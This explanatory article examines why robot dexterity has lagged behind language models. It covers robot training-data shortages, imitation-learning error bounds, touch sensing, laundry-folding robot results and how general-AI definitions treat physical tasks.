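In the sentence "She filled the kettle with water", with each word treated as one token, "water" adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.8 after the first five words. It adds 4.6 if the probability is only 0.01. Training makes a small change to the parameters so that "water" becomes more likely after those words, then repeats this for other words and texts.

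Each word after the first in a text serves as an answer, with the words before it as the question. An article of 1,000 words therefore provides nearly 1,000 exercises, and nobody has to write the questions or mark the answers.

Some of these exercises are trivial, but others require knowledge. Predicting what follows "17 × 24 =" takes arithmetic, and predicting the next step in a repair manual takes some idea of how the machine works. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that language is unusually good training material because generations of people have packed useful abstractions into it, such as words for numbers. They acknowledge that a direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of the success came from the nature of language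 and how much from the amount of it available.

The same formula works for robots. We can replace the tokens with motor commands and train a network to predict the next command from the camera images and commands so far. Internet video is plentiful, but it doesn't record the commands. A video of someone opening a jar shows the hand and the jar, but not how hard the fingers press or how much the wrist twists. Even if it showed these, a robot would need commands for its own joints, which differ from ours.

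In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the roboticist gives another reason why language is easier. A sentence is a one-dimensional string of words from a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000, while a hand can move in around 20 ways, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of ways.

The number of possibilities grows exponentially both with the joints in a hand and with the words in a sentence, so it isn't enough to distinguish movement from language. If each of a hand's 20 joints could take ten positions, the hand would have 10²⁰ poses, while a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 3.2 × 10²¹ five-word strings. A more important difference may be that text can be copied exactly, whereas any recording of a movement leaves something out, and a difference of a millimetre can be enough to break a glass.

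### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, published in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates the shortage of robot training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings and took somewhat less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take about 100,000 years.

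The estimate of 100,000 years for text is reasonable. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would get through 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Meta's Llama 3 model of 2024 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, perhaps 11 trillion words. Reading only eight hours a day would triple the time needed.

The waiting time is much less reliable, because it assumes that people keep collecting data at the same rate. If they collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year, they would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. If the amount grew tenfold each year, they would pass it in the sixth. Goldberg meant the figure as a provocation, and the rest of the article is about how to shorten the wait.

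In November 2025, three months after the article appeared, Generalist AI announced that it had trained a model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That is about 59 years of data per year, so collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years instead of 100,000. Goldberg was still making the argument two months later in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

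It's also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, because engineers no longer start from nothing. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google researchers built RT-2 by taking a language model that could already interpret images and training it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The original model's training already covered what a banana is, so RT-2 only had to learn how to move one. Nobody knows how much of the 100,000 years this saves.

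Hours aren't a good unit either. Goldberg mentions that Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data from parcel-sorting machines, compared with the one year he gives for the largest robot dataset. But data from sorting parcels teaches a robot little about handling shirts. Variety matters more than repetition. In 2024, Lin, Hu and colleagues trained robots on different mixtures of demonstrations and found that new objects and rooms helped a great deal, while more demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping.

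Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. For now, he recommends using traditional engineering to get robots working at particular jobs, so they can collect data while earning money. This is Ambi's own approach, so he has a stake in the argument, but he can also cite Waymo's driverless taxis as an example. Other roboticists disagree about how far to rely on data, and The Robot Report describes a companion article in which researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out the dispute.

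### Answers that a computer can check

Language models had a second advantage in mathematics and programming. Predicting text teaches a model what proofs look like, but a convincing proof can still be wrong. Since about 2024, developers have therefore put much more effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check:

1. The model writes many attempts at the same problem.
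2. A program checks each one. It might compare the final number with the known answer, run the code on test cases, or pass a formal proof to Lean.
3. Training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely.

Nobody has to read the attempts, and a laboratory can run more of them by using more computers. Physical trials are much slower. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes how the company XDOF tests robot arms at six parallel workstations, which complete 480 trials a day, while people label the failed grasps and collisions. At that rate, a million trials would take nearly six years.

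A robot can practise millions of times in simulation, and a program can score the attempts, but the skill must then work on the physical robot. OpenAI solved the cube in simulation about two months after starting the project, and needed another 27 months to solve it with the real hand. Mathematics has no such second stage, because a proof is complete once it passes a computer's checker.

This helps explain why Zaremba's team was disappointed. Reinforcement learning on self-generated data did eventually produce major advances, but in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both reinforcement learning and training on text for a model that scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems.

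Automatic checking has limits in software too, because code can pass every test and still not do what the user wanted.

### Collecting the missing data

Remote operation is the most direct way to record motor commands. A person moves a controller, the robot's arm copies the movement, and a computer stores the camera images and the position of every joint. OpenAI opened a laboratory for this in February 2025. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the laboratory had grown more than fourfold and had about 100 data collectors. Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* reports that it ran around the clock, with workers using 3D-printed controllers to guide cheap arms through chores such as folding laundry.

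If each of those 100 people recorded six usable hours a day for 250 days, they would produce 150,000 hours a year, or about 17 years of data. That is much more than the dataset Goldberg had in mind, but closing the gap at that rate would take nearly 6,000 years.

*Video from the wearer's viewpoint* is cheaper because it requires no robot and people can wear a camera during their normal work. Software estimates where the wrist and fingers are in each frame and converts this into movements for a robot's hand. *EgoScale*, a 2026 paper from Nvidia, describes a model trained on more than 20,000 hours of such video. The model's error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled. The recordings still don't include forces, and the model needed some robot data afterwards to adapt to a real robot.

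Ordinary internet video is more plentiful but harder to use. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would cover only a third of the gap even if every minute showed someone using their hands. He doesn't expect computers to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video in the foreseeable future.

Simulation could provide unlimited data, as it already does for walking robots. But Goldberg considers it unreliable for robot hands, because the outcome depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure accurately.

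Fleets of working robots record real forces on real objects, but general-purpose robots would have to exist before they could collect general-purpose data. Existing factory robots mostly repeat the same movements, and companies save little of what the robots record. Ambi and Waymo work around this problem by starting with one job, having people help remotely when a machine gets stuck, and then moving on to similar jobs.

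| Source | Approximate amount | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model | 100,000 years | Motor commands |
| YouTube | 35,000 years | Motor commands, forces, precise 3D movement |
| Generalist AI's recordings, November 2025 | 31 years | Still a tiny amount compared with text |
| Ambi's parcel robots | 22 years | Variety |
| Nvidia's first-person video | 2 years | Forces, a robot's own commands |

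It would be easier to justify the expense if companies knew what more data would buy. Language researchers have had a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss from the amount of data, since January 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of a sufficiently large model falls roughly as

loss = (C ÷ amount of text)^0.095,

where C is a constant. Ten times as much text multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.8. That's a modest improvement for a lot of text, but it is predictable, and OpenAI could use it to plan bigger models.

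Generalist AI reported a law of the same form for GEN-0, with hours of manipulation in place of text. This is encouraging for robotics because more data was still helping at 270,000 hours. But the law predicts how closely a model will match recorded movements, and a small mismatch can still make a robot drop a plate. The amount of data needed also depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent for language, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data, whereas an exponent of 0.5 would require only four times as much.

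### A language model that moves an arm

OpenAI started its second robotics team in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had agreed that year to build specialised models for the company Figure's humanoid robots. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure said it would develop its own models. According to Shao, OpenAI's researchers thought at the start of 2026 that the best approach to robots was to build on models such as Sora, which generated video and therefore had to represent implicitly some of how objects behave.

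They changed their minds after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026. About a week later, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, which improved over several attempts. Williams explains that earlier language models could break a chore into steps such as "get a rag", but other software had to produce the movements. Astra uses camera images to specify where the gripper should go, and conventional software then calculates the joint angles.

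Astra was good at simple tasks and poor at precise ones. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). It was also slow. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that one round of reasoning took 18.56 seconds, and that putting a pen in a pen holder took four hours and cost $55.

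Astra improved quickly, though. On XDOF's 16 tasks for a pair of real arms, it succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. 量子位 reports that the newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials. In an Nvidia study in simulation, an agent running the original Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, against 51.0% for specialised robot models. O'Shei (2026) warns in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that scores in simulation often don't hold up in real use, and that a robot can't depend on a distant data centre for every movement.

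Astra seriously challenges the data gap as Goldberg framed it. If a model that learned mainly from text, images and software can move an arm this well, robots may need much less than 100,000 years of robot data. This is uncertain because OpenAI had been recording robot arms for a year and a half by then, and outsiders can't tell whether Astra was trained on any of those recordings. The failures with the puzzle piece also fit Goldberg's view that robots don't learn fine contact from text and pictures.

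General models can reduce the need for robot data in other ways too. In one experiment that 数智前线 describes, Astra reviewed the movements that a specialised model proposed, rather than moving the robot itself. This raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without new robot data or retraining.

In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded the second robotics team and moved its researchers into the main research group. The company told Shao that it wanted to speed up its work on robots, and it still hopes to show a humanoid in 2027. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". OpenAI was also losing billions of dollars a quarter and under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation doesn't prove that its researchers are right.

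In 2016 OpenAI predicted that progress on any of its projects would probably benefit the others, and for robots this finally seems to be happening. The order is the reverse of what Rodney Brooks expected, since the machine learned language and mathematics first and then used what it knew to move an arm. Anyone who had followed only OpenAI's robots would have had little warning of Astra, because they would have seen a hand that dropped its cube, a robotics team that was shut down, and a room full of people folding laundry by remote control.

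People who build robots were surprised too. According to 数智前线, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October that his biggest mistake had been not believing enough in AI. He now thinks robots could be tidying rooms on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

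## Folding laundry: why hands are still behind

Laundry has long been a popular test of robots' hands, and the results improved a lot in 2026. By December, one company's robots had folded nearly 2,000 garments in homes that were new to them, with very little human help. But in the company's tests that summer, which left out socks, the robot took more than two minutes to fold a typical garment.

Clothes are difficult because they have no fixed shape. Six numbers describe a wooden block's position and orientation. Describing a T-shirt even roughly, by the positions of 400 points on the cloth, takes 1,200 numbers, and a camera can't see most of those points when the shirt is in a heap. On Robohub, Fung gives the examples of a sleeve hidden under another garment and a pair of trousers twisted around a towel. People shake the clothes out, feel the fabric slip, and adjust their grip with little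 thought.

### How small errors build up

Robots usually learn to fold by imitation. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes a description of the method by Benjie Holson, his colleague at the robot company Robust.AI. A person steers the robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms follow. A neural network learns from recordings of these runs to predict the person's commands. The robot then works alone. It looks, makes the movement the network predicts, and looks again.

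Suppose that folding a shirt takes 30 steps, such as finding a hem or gripping a corner, and that the robot gets each step right 98% of the time. If any failure ruins the fold, the chance of success is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, or about 55%.

To succeed 99% of the time, the robot would have to get 99.97% of its steps right, or fail on only about one in 3,000. Teaching it to recover from slips may be easier. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten slips, only 0.2% of steps end in failure, and its overall success rate rises to 94%.

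This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a robot that learned by imitation is more likely to go wrong after it has already made a mistake. If the gripper closes just short of the hem, the next camera image shows an empty gripper beside a crumpled shirt. The person who gave the demonstrations rarely missed, so the network has few examples of what to do next. It outputs a poor movement, which leads to an even less familiar situation, a process roboticists call *compounding error*.

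Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Let T be the number of steps, let ε be the chance of a wrong command in the situations that the demonstrations cover, and let each bad step cost at most 1. Then, compared with the demonstrator,

extra cost ≤ T²ε.

In a task of T steps, the robot could make its first mistake at any step, with a probability of about ε each time. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes. This limits the expected number of mistakes to about T × ε × T, or εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the expected number of mistakes.

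Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks really are this bad, and offer a remedy called DAgger. The robot tries the task, and a teacher goes through the situations it got into and gives the right command for each one. The network then trains on these corrections along with the original demonstrations, and the cycle repeats. The robot thus learns what to do after its own mistakes. With this method the bound becomes

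extra cost ≤ uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the robot itself gets into, and u is the most that one mistake can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. The table uses an error rate of one in 1,000 and assumes that a mistake costs at most five steps to put right.

| Steps in the task | Worst case, copying alone | Worst case, with a teacher's corrections |
|---|---|---|
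| 30 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 120 | 14.4 | 0.6 |

The teacher helps only if mistakes can be fixed. If even the teacher can't undo a mistake, u can be as large as the number of steps, and the total error can again grow with the square of that number.

### Why copying movements is harder than copying text

Language models also face compounding error, because each word a model writes depends on the words it has already written. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the problem is less serious for language models because a network that copies text can choose exactly the same word as the writer. When a network copies movements, it makes some small error at every step, such as turning a joint by 31.3 degrees where the person turned it by 31.4.

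When choices are discrete, as words are, errors grow no faster than a power of the task's length. With the loss used to train language models, the length may not matter at all in some settings. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous. An error of one millimetre that grows by 10% at each step reaches 17 millimetres after 30 steps and 30 centimetres after 60.

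This can happen even in a stable system, where a small disturbance would die away if the robot did nothing. The proof uses two machines that react differently to the same correction. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has, and a correction that steadies one pushes the other further off course. Doing nothing would be safe on either machine, but it wouldn't copy the demonstrator. Any simple imitator that copies the demonstrations well will therefore go badly wrong on one of the machines.

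The result is a worst case, and for stable systems it covers only fairly simple imitators, whose commands vary smoothly with the current situation. Roboticists had already adopted more complicated ones. In *action chunking*, the network chooses several movements at once and the robot carries them out before it looks again. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement, so it can produce quite different movements in the same situation. Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on a simulated system designed to be difficult. The diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary copying, and chunks of four or eight movements reduced the drift further.

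Better demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the practice of adding random disturbances to some demonstrations. The demonstrator has to recover from them, so the recordings include corrections that a perfect performance would lack, and may teach the network better as a result.

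### A draft and a dropped glass

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in writing than in housework. A language model can write ten drafts and keep the best, or go back to an earlier version when an argument fails. A system that looks for proofs can fail thousands of times and still succeed, because Lean rejects the bad attempts before anyone relies on them. A robot that drops and breaks a wine glass can't undo the damage. Software agents can also do lasting damage, for example by deleting files, but people can usually keep a backup.

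A robot can shake out a badly folded shirt and start again, and dropping the shirt does no harm, whereas one mistake with a glass can break it. This may be why folding is one of the first delicate household tasks that robots have learned to do well. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, quotes Ziad Khoury, the founder of the French company Gobano Robotics, as saying that its towel-folding machines "try, fail sometimes, but eventually get there".

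### Touch, hands and reaction time

Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. She then tried with numb fingertips. According to Brooks, she could still see her hand and feel the forces in her muscles, but she failed several times to pick up a match, fumbled as she turned it round, and took four times as long.

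A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. A camera can detect a slip only once the object has visibly moved, and the robot's own fingers may block its view.

The match experiment doesn't show that a machine needs touch, because the woman had learned the task with touch and had no time to practise without it. One of Brooks's readers mentioned someone born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well below what factory work or nursing requires. People with normal touch can also find something in a bag without looking, as Brooks pointed out, and cameras can't help a robot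 do this.

Building a better hand is difficult because all its parts must fit in a small space. Newman counts roughly two dozen ways a human hand can bend, and some robot hands have as many as 27. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, but sensors that small don't survive heavy use. No robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability of a human hand. Most industrial robots still use suction cups or a pair of fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks reports that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds of two-fingered gripper, but that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

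Robots also have to react quickly. In Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026), in *CoBoVLA*, the larger robot models take between 87 and 219 milliseconds to choose their next movements, on a fast graphics card. A glass that slips out of a gripper falls

½ × 9.8 × 0.219² ≈ 0.24 metres

in 219 milliseconds, so it may well have hit the worktop before the robot starts to respond. At 87 milliseconds it has fallen about four centimetres. Action chunking makes this worse, because the robot carries out several movements before it looks again. Engineers can get round the delay by giving a simpler, faster program control of the grip, but that program still needs a sensor to detect the slip.

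### Why simulated contact misleads

Simulation taught robots to walk, but it is less reliable for hands because tiny errors can decide whether a grip holds. Suppose a robot pinches a 150-gram T-shirt between two fingers, each pressing with a force of two newtons. Friction can support up to

2 × friction coefficient × 2 newtons,

and the shirt weighs about 1.47 newtons. If the coefficient is 0.40, friction can support 1.6 newtons and the shirt stays put. If it is 0.35, friction can support only 1.4 newtons and the shirt slides out. A simulation that gets the friction wrong by an eighth can therefore teach the robot a grip that never works. In reality the coefficient varies with the fabric, the dampness and the wear on the fingertips.

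If engineers vary the friction in simulation, as they do for walking robots, the robot will probably learn to squeeze harder so that its grip works on every surface. That's fine for a T-shirt, but the extra force might break a glass. Cloth adds another difficulty because it bends everywhere and touches itself in many places, and each contact can stick or slide.

### Brooks's case against learning from video

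Brooks's main argument in his September 2025 essay is that robot companies are collecting the wrong data. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, he notes, but in each case people already had a way to record what mattered. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, cameras preserved what a viewer needs, and writing let people far away understand a message. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording touch and playing it back.

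Two of the leading companies planned to train their robots without touch data. Figure intended to teach its humanoids new skills from first-person video. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did chores such as folding T-shirts. Brooks expected this to fail because video doesn't record the forces involved.

He also suspected that the companies were trying to learn the wrong thing. Most robot networks go directly from what the sensors detect to the next movement. People seem to follow a plan, such as "find the collar, then the sleeves", and use touch to adjust it as they go.

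Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use may improve markedly but will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has a business interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and potential investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over. But he has also built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories, so he knows the difficulties first-hand.

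Brooks was arguing against an announcement by Figure, which had claimed that humanoids have a special advantage because they see from a similar viewpoint to people and move in similar ways, so knowledge should transfer directly from everyday video. Figure's argument covers the shape of the movement but not how hard to press.

Another reader replied to Brooks's essay with a stronger argument for video. Language models mastered language from text alone, which sceptics had thought impossible because people learn words by connecting them to things and feelings. Perhaps enough video could likewise produce dexterity without touch. Brooks can hardly dismiss this, since he argued in 1990 that intelligence needs grounding in the physical world. He now acknowledges that language models succeeded with "none of the long expected grounding", and that the change made his head spin.

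A model that learns from text has the same input as a human reader, but a video leaves out much of what the person in it could feel. A model might infer some of the forces from how skin and objects move, but nobody yet knows whether that is enough for more delicate work.

### What laundry robots could do by December 2026

The best published evidence comes from Memo, a robot made by the American company Sunday. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that in a July test, Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in rooms it had never seen. The clothes started in baskets or in piles on a bed, and the robot had no extra training for any of the homes. Two people checked each result against rules Sunday had set beforehand, and the company published a video of every attempt.

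Sunday argues that a success rate means little unless a company also states the range of conditions and how much extra training each new home requires. This standard is sensible because folding one towel on one table 99% of the time is much easier than folding varied clothes in different homes at the same rate. Sunday's own range was broad, with nine types of garment in sizes up to 8XL, but it excluded socks, bras and underwear. Success rates varied slightly by type, from 100% for shorts and polo shirts to 94.7% for blouses, though the sample included only 19 blouses.

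Memo was slow, taking a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per successful fold. Nine out of ten T-shirts took longer than 110 seconds. At the average speed, a pile of 20 garments would take about 46 minutes. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 were forecasting a robot as fast as a clothing-shop worker, and Memo is much slower than that. A slow robot can still be useful at home because it can fold while the owners are out.

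Sunday also tested what made the robot work in unfamiliar places. It trained several versions of the model on different shares of its general data, which it collected from people using special recording equipment. It then gave each version the same additional training in the company's rooms.

| Share of general data used | Success in familiar settings | Success in unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
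| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Each success rate is based on 50 attempts, so even a robot that scored 100% could have a true failure rate of several per cent. In the first row, a robot trained only in the company's rooms looked almost perfect there and nearly useless elsewhere. Anyone watching a demonstration filmed in those rooms could not have told this robot apart from the version that worked everywhere.

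Sunday put Memo in 20 homes in the autumn. According to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), the robots carried out 121 folding jobs over several weeks and handled 1,860 garments. They worked without a remote operator 99.8% of the time, and no hardware broke. If these garments took as long as those in July, the robots worked for about 72 hours, and people helped for less than ten minutes. The 99.8% figure measures how independently the robots worked, not how well they folded. The families had volunteered through a waiting list, so they may have been more patient than most customers.

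Gobano's machine does a narrower job. It worked an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry, picking white towels from a heap and folding them, with a success rate of 99.5%. DeGeurin reports that it folded 68% as many towels per hour as a human worker. At that rate, a person would need about 12 hours to fold what the machine folded in its shift.

These are specialist systems. The general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra still failed most of XDOF's trials on a broader range of tasks. Memo can also vacuum, fasten zips and make coffee, but Sunday hadn't yet tested those skills as thoroughly as its folding.

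PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave Robotics began taking orders in July for Isaac 1, a laundry robot that costs $7,999, or $449 a month. The humanoid NEO costs $20,000, and a person with a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely for some chores. Folding is only one part of laundry, and none of these results contradicts Fung's statement in October that no robot could reliably do the whole job.

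Sunday's results do weaken part of Brooks's case. In January 2026 he wrote that whenever humanoid companies demonstrated manipulation in person, someone was operating the robot remotely, and that their plans for customers' homes relied on remote operators too. Within a year Memo was working in 20 homes with almost no human help.

But the results don't refute his argument about touch, because folding needs less of it than one might think. Holson wrote that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts with a simple pinch, can see whether its grip is good, and needs a precision of only one to three centimetres. Sunday's rules are similarly tolerant, deducting a point for misaligned edges only if they differ by more than two inches (about five centimetres). Sunday's training data also came from people wearing sensors, so the robot's success is little evidence of what a robot can learn from video alone.

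Holson has proposed harder tests, all of which an eight-year-old can do. In one, the robot has to hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand. Sunday showed an earlier model pairing socks and rolling them into balls, which requires both delicate pinching and strong stretching. A published success rate for this sock task in unfamiliar homes would be better evidence against Brooks than more T-shirt folding.

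### Adding movement to a model that knows words and pictures

Many robot developers now start with a *vision-language model*, a neural network that has learned to connect pictures with text. They then train it on robot demonstrations to produce movements, and call the result a *vision-language-action model*. Google built RT-2 this way.

In the setup Arora and colleagues describe, the model receives an instruction, images from two cameras, and eight numbers for the position of the arm and its gripper. It produces seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to turn it, and one to open or close it. Some models treat these movements as tokens, like words. Others have an extra part that produces continuous values, often by gradually refining random numbers, as a diffusion policy does.

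The best of these models succeed 96–98% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. A tiny program that replaces the instruction with a task number scores 95.8%, so a high score doesn't require understanding the instructions. Much of the models' apparent understanding is familiarity with particular wording. When researchers reworded the instructions, success rates fell by between 22 and 52 percentage points. One small model, SmolVLA, dropped from 83% to 8%.

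Arora and colleagues built a model that converts an instruction into a short code, then moves the arm using only that code. They had a language model write about 27,000 rewordings and trained the part that produces the code to give the same code for sentences with the same meaning. The model succeeded on 81.1% of reworded instructions it hadn't seen, with no new robot demonstrations for the rewordings. It succeeded 91% of the time when it produced the right code and 27% when it didn't. Most of its remaining failures therefore came from misunderstanding the instruction, although the tests were in simulation, where handling objects is easier than in the real world.

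So knowledge from text and pictures can make a robot better with its hands, which again reverses the order Brooks expected in 1990. But such knowledge doesn't replace experience of handling things. In Sunday's test, adding 12% of its data on people doing tasks raised success in unfamiliar settings from 14% to 90%.

### Why did walking come first?

Several explanations for why robots lagged behind language models sound plausible. One test is whether they also explain why robots became good at walking before they became good at handling objects. Walking is the older skill, since animals walked on land hundreds of millions of years before any had hands like ours.

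| Explanation for the lag | Which skill it suggests robots would master first |
|---|---|
| Older skills are harder to engineer | Handling objects |
| Robots lack data | Walking, because simulation can supply the data |
| Errors and hardware | Walking |
| Too little research | Neither |

The evolutionary explanation doesn't fit the order in which robots gained these skills. If the oldest skills are the hardest to engineer, robots should have learned to fold shirts before they could walk. Yet four-legged robots learned to walk before robots had good hands, even though walking on four legs is far older than gripping branches. Two-legged robots are weaker evidence against the explanation, because walking on two legs is only a few million years old and our ancestors were gripping branches long before that.

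A lack of data better explains why hands lag behind legs, but the explanation also depends on the physics of contact. Nobody had a huge archive of recorded robot walking either. Engineers could do without one because feet make few and fairly simple contacts, so simulated walking transfers well to real robots. Data for hands is scarce partly because their contact with objects is hard to simulate.

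Errors and hardware give a more direct reason to expect robots to walk before they can fold laundry. A walking robot can often correct a bad step with the next one, and it needs little sense of touch beyond force sensors in its feet. A hand needs many small motors and sensors in a tight space, and some of its mistakes are permanent. Falls can still injure people, and doubling a robot's height multiplies the energy involved by at least eight, so Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it walks. But most falls happen in simulation, where they can't injure anyone.

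Neglect can't be the main reason that robot hands lagged behind legs. Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled hand stacking blocks at MIT by 1961, and researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo were working on two-legged walking by the mid-1960s. Industry then spent far more on arms and grippers, which it could sell to factories, than on legs. However, much of that money went into handling identical parts in fixed positions, so it may have done little for laundry.

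The remaining explanations are a lack of data and the difficulty of contact. Either could explain why robots learned to walk before they could handle objects well. Sunday's experiment gives some support to the data explanation, because the robot's success in unfamiliar settings rose from 14% to 100% with the same hands. For folding, at least, the hardware was already good enough. Tasks involving buttons, matches or the contents of a bag would better test whether more data can make up for a poor sense of touch.

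## Definitions of general AI that require physical tasks, and those that do not

Whether clumsy hands hold up general AI depends on whether its definition includes physical tasks, and the best-known definitions disagree about that.

### A cup of coffee and a model Ferrari

The best-known physical test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to Assembly Magazine, he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. The prediction market *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's...* gives the usual wording, which requires the robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, work out which tools and ingredients it needs, and make the coffee. In November 2025, traders there put the chance of a robot passing before 2029 at 56%.

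The coffee test is difficult because the house is unfamiliar, not because making coffee is hard, since office machines have done that for decades. Sunday's folding robot did badly in unfamiliar places when it had been trained only in the company's own rooms. Passing the coffee test would show that a robot can find its way around, recognise objects and handle them, but not that it can read a contract.

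Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has a broader definition of general AI. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria. A single software system has to be able to:

1. hold a two-hour conversation, with text, images and sound, while judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask it as a machine
2. assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
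3. average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects
4. solve programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews.

One successful demonstration of the model car is enough, so a robot that usually drops the wheels could still pass. But the system has to meet every condition, which means that

date of general AI = the latest of the four dates on which AI meets each condition.

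If forecasters were 95% sure that AI would meet each of the other conditions by the end of 2028, but only 30% sure about the car, they could give general AI at most a 30% chance by then. Adding a condition can only leave the date unchanged or make it later.

Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which needs no body. That question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), also sets four conditions. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thought language models had met three of them by February 2026: an easier conversation test, a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, and a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. He thought only the fourth, a classic Atari video game, remained.

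Metaculus displays a median forecast for each question, and these medians have moved a lot:

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI (no body) | General AI (with a robot) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Between 26 July and 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

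By 6 December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* forecast 15 April 2030 for the definition that requires a robot, nearly three years earlier than the Metaculus forecast from June.

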